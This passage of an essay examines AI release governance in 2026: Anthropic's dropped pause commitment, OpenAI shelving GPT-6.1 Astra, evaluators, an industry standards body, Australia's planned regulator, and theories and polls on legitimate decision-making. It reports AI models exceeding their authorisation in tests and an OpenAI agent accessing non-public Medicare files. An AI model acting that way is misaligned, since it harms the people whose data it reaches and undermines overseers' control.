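The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, implied that the company would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In a later version, Anthropic still promised to reduce the risk "to acceptable levels" while required safeguards were missing. In February 2026, it replaced this promise with the current system of risk reports and clauses about competitors.

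Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust, which has no veto. The changes don't require agreement from anyone outside the company.

Anthropic published fairly full reasons for dropping the promise. It said that the thresholds were too ambiguous to persuade others that the danger was real, that the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation, and that a single company could not meet the highest standards. As an example, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". It feared that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It also rejected the option of keeping the promise but defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could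 easily comply. It considered this worse because the promise would have looked intact.

The post leaves out estimates that seem important, of how much risk Anthropic would add by continuing and how much safety research it would lose by stopping, so readers can't tell how close the decision was. Anthropic also doesn't consider whether other companies would copy the change, which seems important too. It says in the post that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one, so other companies could also follow it in withdrawing promises.

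Anthropic could also have kept the promise and asked for a public exception when the situation it feared arose, which by its own account had not yet happened. But a company that rewrites its rules during a crisis looks worse than one that does so beforehand, and Anthropic said it wanted to act before it reached the higher levels.

Calvin includes the change in a list of actions that make him doubt what Anthropic stands for. Amodei answered with his own list, including the delay of Mythos and very strict biology filters, and said these had cost the company a lot. The six-week delay in November would belong on the same list. These actions show that Anthropic sometimes pauses or holds back without being required to. They don't replace the promise, because a regulator or a rival can't plan around a company's good intentions the way it can around a promise.

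### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release in September because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal.

Under the company's framework, this decision was up to its leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, and the board could step in. No law or outside body required the decision.

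According to press reports, OpenAI said it had to balance capability against unauthorised behaviour, but it gave no figures. To check the decision, an outsider would want to know how often the model exceeded its authority, what it did when that happened, and how much more useful work it completed than the model customers already had. The first table gives this information for the invented case. Someone with w = 1 and someone with w = 3 could both read OpenAI's statement without knowing whether they agreed with the decision.

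OpenAI could instead have given the model to a few vetted customers, or let it answer questions but not take actions. Either might have kept much of the benefit with a small part of the risk. There may be good reasons why neither would have worked, but other developers can learn very little from a careful decision with a short explanation. Shelving a public release also leaves open what the company may do with the model internally, where a system that exceeds its authority could damage the company's own computers or other people's.

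Demanding as much explanation for caution as for risk would be unfair. A delay harms customers less than a severe failure harms its victims, and a delay is easier to reverse. If OpenAI had to write a hundred pages every time it held a model back, it might hold fewer back. But the public still needs some figures, because without them a company could describe an ordinary commercial delay as a sacrifice for safety.

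### Outside evaluators and auditors

In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who would have permanent access to a company's systems, similar to the access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. He wants the law to require them.

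Evaluators like these could improve the evidence in a dispute by noticing that a test was badly designed or that a report left out a bad result, problems that a reviewer who sees only the finished document might miss. They don't vote on releases. Their influence depends on what they may publish and on whether a company can remove them.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An executive order signed in June had already set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

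Illinois's audits apply the same idea at the state level. An auditor normally compares what a company did with what a law or the company's own framework requires. If the framework allows 20 failures per 10,000 runs, Full release passes, and the auditor has no reason to ask whether 8 would have been better. Federal legislation could also displace state rules. One of Calvin's complaints is about a draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law, although Mowshowitz notes that Amodei has since opposed broad federal preemption.

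### The companies' own standards body

OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a common standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or in early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors.

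Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run their proposed AI safety body, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). They were still considering whether the body should test models itself, and no one had set out what it could do to a company that ignored it.

The model for this body is FINRA, the industry-run regulator of American stockbrokers. FINRA has powers that the new authority would lack, at least at first. American law requires most brokers to join it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency approves its rules. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

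Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has made a similar criticism. If the three companies pay for the authority and can leave it, they might drop a strict standard the first time it is expensive to apply. The companies could reply that a federal body would take a long time to set up and would lack expertise. People in the industry already say that the government's testing centre lacks the money and technical skill to test the most complex systems. That is a reason to start with an industry body, but not to leave it without public oversight.

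Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination. He thinks each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, and that no private or public body should govern it. This view has some merit, because if three leading companies write the standards, they could make them too expensive for smaller rivals to meet, or build the same mistake into everyone's tests. Meta can also point to its own restraint, since Zuckerberg said in September that it had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

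His position works best for harm to customers, who can switch suppliers. It works much less well for a stranger whose computer a model breaks into, because she never chose a supplier. At Meta, where one man controls the votes, the company's responsibility comes down to how much safety he would give up for more capability.

### Australia's planned regulator

Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate for a regulator with real penalties. It acted after an OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public files linked to an old data portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The incident happened in June but became public only in late September, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

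Under proposed rules, frontier AI companies in Australia would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks and report incidents quickly. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, notes that there was no draft law, starting date or definition of which companies the rules would cover.

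Most of these duties, such as reporting an incident in time, are ones a company either meets or doesn't. But to enforce the duty to manage serious risks, a regulator would have to decide how much management is enough, and so how much usefulness a developer must give up. The drafters could borrow the "reasonably practicable" test from Australian workplace law, which at least makes clear whether to favor safety or usefulness.

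Other governments have asked for less. Britain's AI Security Institute gives technical advice on best practice but does not seek to impose requirements. Canada, France and four other countries backed a "Paris call" under which companies including Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the agreement, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

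These bodies differ in whether they weigh safety against benefit or only check what a company has done:

| Body | Role in weighing safety against benefit |
|---|---|
| Company leadership | Weighs them for each release, without a published rate |
| OpenAI's board committee | Can weigh them, since it can halt a release that the thresholds permit |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Weighs them only when its approval is necessary |
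| Embedded evaluators | Examine facts and practices |
| Auditors under the accord or in Illinois | Check compliance |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Would weigh them when it writes its standards |
| Australia's regulator | Would mostly check compliance, depending on the law |

A body that writes standards has more influence on the balance than one that checks them, even if it never looks at a particular model. For example, if the new authority allowed at most 10 failures per 10,000 runs, it would rule out Full release for every member. The public would have no vote on that number, whereas it would have one in the last stage of Landemore's plan for a global assembly. Amodei's outline for legislation would give elected lawmakers part of the choice, because it includes speed limits on AI that improves itself. The outline leaves open how fast is too fast, so somebody would still have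 to decide that.

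## What makes a decision legitimate and accepted

OpenAI's Sam Altman said in the autumn of 2026 that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected him to make that choice. Her objection is about moral legitimacy, and it assumes that the right to decide must come from the people affected, which philosophers disagree about. Whether people would accept Altman's decision is a separate question, which experiments and polls can help answer.

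### Judging a procedure by its results

Instrumentalists think the best procedure is the one with the best results. Richard Arneson defends this view in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003). A vote gives a person some power over other people, and Arneson thinks nobody has a basic right to such power. He supports democracy because he expects it to protect people's rights and interests better than the alternatives. On this view, if a panel of engineers reliably made better release decisions than the public, the panel should make them. Altman's lack of an electoral mandate would then matter only indirectly, for example if his company's profits from releases tended to make him choose badly.

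Suppose a vote among customers always selects Full release and an expert panel always selects Restricted release. An instrumentalist can't rank the two procedures without ranking their results. The vote is better if w is 1, the panel is better if w is 2, and if no rate is correct, neither may be better. Instrumentalists can still reject a procedure that tends to select Weak restriction, but they may be left with several decent procedures and no way to say which has the right to decide. They could also count other results, such as how quickly each procedure works or how many people obey it, but they would then have to weigh those against failures and completed tasks.

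### An equal say

For democratic proceduralists, an equal say matters in itself. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron argues that when people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be, majority voting respects them because it counts everyone's judgement equally. Thomas Christiano adds in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people must be able to see that society treats them as equals. Everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour their own interests, so someone without a say couldn't be confident that the people in charge had given her interests equal weight, even if they had.

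If stakeholders with rates of 1, 2 and 3 vote and Restricted release wins, proceduralists think the result binds all three, although nobody has shown it is the best option. A losing voter who overrode it would be treating her own judgement as worth more than the others'. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) similarly thinks the main task is to find a fair process for choosing the values that guide AI, since people will go on disagreeing about which moral theory is true.

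Proceduralists don't need to rank the results, which is a large advantage when safety and capability have no common measure. However, equal votes don't always determine a single winner. The users, the safety team and the critic had one vote each under every agenda, but three agendas produced three different winners, so the losers could fairly say that equal votes didn't require that outcome.

Most proceduralists also accept some limits on majority authority. Christiano thinks a majority loses its authority if it takes away a minority's vote or basic liberties. A vote for Weak restriction does neither, so it would presumably bind people, even though it means 4 more failures and 5 percentage points less work than Restricted release. Someone who thinks an equal say isn't worth that loss, and would let a panel overrule the voters, needs an exchange rate between equality and results, which looks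 even harder to find than w.

### Better than a coin toss

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that equality can't be the whole reason to obey a vote, because a coin toss also treats everyone's opinion equally by ignoring all of them. A jury's verdict normally binds people even when it is mistaken, and he thinks this is partly because trials find the truth more often than chance would. For democracy to be legitimate, he thinks it must also do better than a random procedure, and it must be the best, or nearly the best, of the procedures that people can defend to every reasonable point of view. He thinks rule by experts can't be defended this way, because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

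Without a common measure, it is hard to judge whether a procedure does better than random choice. Suppose the developer picks one of its four options at random, with equal odds. On average, this completes 63.75% of the tasks with 10.5 failures. A procedure that always selects Restricted release completes more tasks with fewer failures. One that always selects Full release does better than random choice only if the rate w is below about 1.71, so people who consider every rate from 1 to 2 reasonable can't say whether it does better.

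Estlund makes the test easier by focusing on disasters such as war, famine and epidemics, which people with very different values all want to avoid. If a procedure reliably rejected the absurd option with 5,000 failures, that would count in its favour. But if no rate is correct, a vote between Full release and Restricted release can't be more accurate than a coin toss. Estlund could reply that nobody knows beforehand which decisions are like this, so we should judge the procedure by its record over all decisions.

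### Justifying a risk to the person who bears it

The contractualist T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, and different people's objections can't be added together. In his example, a technician named Jones is trapped in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him no matter how many people are watching, because no single viewer's disappointment is as serious as Jones's pain.

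A contractualist therefore wouldn't justify Full release by the total amount of work the model completes. The stranger whose computer the model breaks into might reasonably reject Full release even if every customer voted for it. Gabriel similarly describes rights as claims that individuals hold against groups and that "resist aggregation".

Contractualists disagree about whether to assess the stranger's complaint before or after the accident. Suppose the model makes 10 million runs a year in a population of 300 million, fails as often in use as it did in testing, and harms strangers in half of its failures. Full release would cause 12,000 more failures a year than Restricted release, and 6,000 of them would harm strangers. Before any accident, each stranger faces an extra risk of about 1 in 50,000, which seems to give them a weaker complaint than a customer who loses 15 of every 100 hard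 tasks. Afterwards, thousands of people have suffered a break-in, and any one of them may have a stronger complaint than the customer.

Johann Frick defends the first approach in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He points out that vaccinating a large population can be a good bet for every child even though some will almost certainly die. His argument is less convincing for an AI release, because a vaccinated child benefits from the programme that puts her at risk, while the stranger may get nothing from the model.

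Contractualists avoid adding complaints together, but they still have to compare one complaint with another. Comparing Jones's complaint with a football fan's is easy, but comparing the complaint of someone whose records a model wiped with that of a patient who waited six weeks for a medical tool is much harder. If neither complaint is stronger, perhaps both people can reasonably reject the option that harms them, and the developer has no permissible option. Or perhaps neither can, so both options are permissible and the developer still needs a procedure for choosing between them. Scanlon's theory doesn't say who should run that procedure.

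### Votes, discussion and explanations

People may not accept a decision just because a philosopher would call it legitimate. Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam (2012), in *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs*, gave 12 Swedish high-school classes (215 pupils in all) about $15 per pupil, which each class could keep or give to charity. They randomly assigned three classes to each of four procedures for making that choice, then asked the pupils how fair the decision-making had been.

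| Procedure | Average fairness rating, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Pupils discussed and voted | 5.9 |
| Pupils voted without discussion | 6.0 |
| Teacher decided after a discussion | 4.8 |
| Teacher decided without discussion | 3.6 |

Voting raised the ratings more than discussion did, and discussion before a vote made no significant difference. When the teacher decided, discussion seemed to help, though the effect fell just short of significance in one of the statistical checks. Pupils who voted or discussed felt they had more influence, which largely explained their higher ratings, but they didn't generally think the decision was better. The researchers had earlier found that people considered decisions more legitimate when they were made by direct vote than by experts or elected representatives.

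With only three classes per procedure, the exact effects are uncertain. A teacher who can ignore the whole class is also a weak comparison. Still, the results are somewhat encouraging for organisers of advisory assemblies, since pupils valued a discussion even when they knew the teacher could disregard it.

Explanations may also help after a decision behind closed doors. The political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) compared open and closed decision-making experimentally in *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (She is not the de Fine Licht who analysed the Swedish employment service.) They concluded that decision-makers can significantly increase acceptance of a procedure by carefully explaining the decision afterwards. Letting people watch the whole process worked better than this only if they saw respectful, rational argument. A developer's board might therefore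 gain little by broadcasting a bad-tempered meeting about a release.

### Getting the preferred outcome

Fairness ratings don't show whether people will accept a decision they dislike. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Esaiasson and colleagues examined this in 27 experimental comparisons, most of them with high-school pupils. Participants read about a decision in 18 of the comparisons, and the other 9 used real decisions about money, like the one in the classrooms.

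The researchers first asked participants which outcome they preferred. They then varied the procedure and the result, and asked how willing participants were to accept and comply with the decision. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Comparison | Effect of the procedure on acceptance | Effect of getting the preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum instead of experts, ban on religious symbols in schools, 312 adults | 0.10 | 0.40 |
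| Simple average of all 27 comparisons | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Referendum instead of elected representatives, ban on begging, 1,001 adults | 0.02 | 0.42 |

The last row comes from a 28th experiment, which used a panel of randomly recruited Swedish adults and an issue prominent in national politics. The referendum's effect there was too small to distinguish from zero. The average in the middle row is only a rough guide, because the experiments differed in size and design.

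In 25 of the 27 comparisons, the outcome also influenced how fair people thought the procedure was. In the begging experiment, getting the preferred outcome raised fairness ratings by 0.26, while holding a referendum raised them by 0.12. So when losers call a procedure unfair, it may be partly because they lost.

In the begging experiment, a referendum would raise average acceptance by 0.024. By the researchers' figures, choosing an outcome preferred by 6 more people in 100 would raise it about as much. Allowing for sampling error, that number could be as high as about 14. A developer that wants acceptance therefore has a reason to look for a popular option before redesigning the procedure. But each experiment offered only two outcomes, so the results don't show how people react to getting their second choice, which a compromise such as Restricted release might give both the users and the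 critic.

Other experiments support the main finding, although some find a larger effect of procedures. Sveinung Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (2017) reports two survey experiments in which members of the general population found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

A Norwegian experiment by Arnesen and Yvette Peters found that people more readily accept decisions by a group of people like them, chosen for their expertise, and that this resemblance reduces the effect of an unfavourable result. This suggests that people may be more willing to accept decisions by a citizens' assembly that resembles the public, though its members are usually chosen by lot rather than for expertise. A study of 183 pupils by Esaiasson and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived fairness or acceptance between representatives chosen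 by lot and elected ones.

Comparing procedures with outcomes is arguably unfair, because a government can't satisfy everyone in a contested decision, but it can choose how to decide. Even an effect of 0.10 could be useful if it leads a few developers not to evade a rule. Esaiasson and colleagues also suggest that fair procedures may build trust over many decisions, which a study of one decision would miss.

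In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) hopes that people will accept AI's trade-offs if they have helped to shape them. He cites Audrey Tang's finding that Taiwanese citizens' trust in their government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, as it adopted new ways of consulting them. Public participation may have contributed, but Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and handled the start of the pandemic well. The Swedish experiments are a better guide to the effect of participation alone, and they suggest that it has only a modest effect on people's acceptance of any one decision.

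### How much speed people would give up for safety

Polls consistently find that Americans want AI companies to be more careful. The autumn 2026 figures below come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

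| Poll of US adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Require independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 1,277 people, ended 20 September | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Reuters/Ipsos, the same poll | Is safe and responsible development or staying ahead of the world more important? | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
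| AP-NORC, reported 8 October | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

These answers partly reflect views that people held before the accidents of summer 2026. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% of respondents wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 2025). About 8 in 10 voters favoured careful over rapid development in a December 2025 Fox News poll (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

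None of these questions includes a figure for how much development would slow. Someone who would accept a week's delay and someone who would accept ten years could both support Quinnipiac's standards. Even a person who sets w at 0.5, and so prefers Full release, might support standards that forbid the absurd option with 5,000 failures. The 86% is strong evidence for having some standards, but a developer can't use it to choose among Full release, Restricted release and Delay.

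Quinnipiac came closer by offering four speeds. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Another 14% wanted to keep the present speed and 5% wanted to go faster, according to the Egyptian outlet Elbalad News. Choi Won-jin of the Korean agency Newspim reports that Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September. If preferences are single-peaked, slowing down would beat stopping by 66% to 30% and the present speed by 77% to 19%.

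Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternatives offered. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place, roughly twice the share who favoured stopping in Quinnipiac's poll. "Pause" sounds milder than "stop", and the Journal's question also covered data centres, which many people oppose for other reasons. Very few of the 2,051 adults polled from 16 to 18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted to stop AI completely.

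People also want things that may conflict. Most of the CBS respondents wanted to slow AI down, yet most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. In an earlier Gallup poll, 79% considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, though Americans still preferred to keep safety rules even if they slowed development. The United States could slow down and still develop AI faster than China if China slowed down too. Otherwise a government would have to disappoint people on one of these wishes, and the polls don't show which they would mind more.

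### Who people want to decide

Americans agree less about who should be in charge. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that they trust independent experts outside government and the AI industry more than any other group to regulate AI. In the same October report, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% less. Most respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, and CBS found support for companies and government sharing responsibility.

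These answers are compatible, since someone could want experts to write the rules, officials to enforce them and companies to follow them. The clearest finding is that people don't want companies to decide alone. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose between policies in a June 2026 poll, mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative offered (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). A policy that wins every such contest is a strong candidate under majority rule. But the institute campaigns on AI safety and chose the alternatives, so another pollster might find a policy that beats mandatory standards.

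Support for an independent regulator extends beyond the United States. Social Europe (2026) describes a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, including Germany, Poland, South Korea and the United States. A majority in each country favoured an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. The article dates the survey to spring 2024 in one place and to between 2024 and 2025 in another, both before the accidents of 2026. Respondents were about equally willing to have AI governed nationally and internationally.

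The same survey asked how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers. Support for strict rules was highest when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, lower when profits rose, and lowest when AI also created new jobs. People seem to trade harms against benefits, but they care what the benefits are and who receives them. The invented case leaves this out because its capability column counts a completed task the same whether it helps a patient or increases a company's profits.

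### Acceptance without a right, and a right without acceptance

Austin cites the 86% in Quinnipiac's poll to argue that officials who favour speed have replaced the people's will with their own preferences. The poll supports her complaint that they are ignoring public opinion, but popularity alone wouldn't give a decision-maker the right to decide. As Gabriel points out, people could be mistaken, so we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what they already believe.

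People may also accept a decision for reasons unrelated to who had the right to make it. If every customer wants Full release, the developer can announce it without consulting anyone and expect them to be content. The strangers at risk may never hear about it, so their silence isn't consent. An honest explanation can also win acceptance, which is welcome, but a company that chose for profit and found a respectable reason afterwards might persuade people just as well.

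People may also reject a decision made by someone with the right to make it. Suppose an elected parliament sets w at 2 after a fair debate, and a developer has to use Restricted release. Based on the Swedish evidence, we should expect people who wanted Full release to be much less willing to comply than those who got their way, and to think less of the procedure. Some might refuse because they distrust politicians, even if this parliament has done nothing to deserve it.

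Whether their refusal weakens parliament's right to decide depends on the moral theory. If so many developers evaded the rule that it prevented few failures, an instrumentalist might conclude that some other body should decide. Waldron would probably say the developers were wrongly putting their own judgement above everyone else's, and that parliament still had the right to decide. For Scanlon, the number of people who refused wouldn't matter, but one person with a reasonable objection could be enough to show the rule was wrong.
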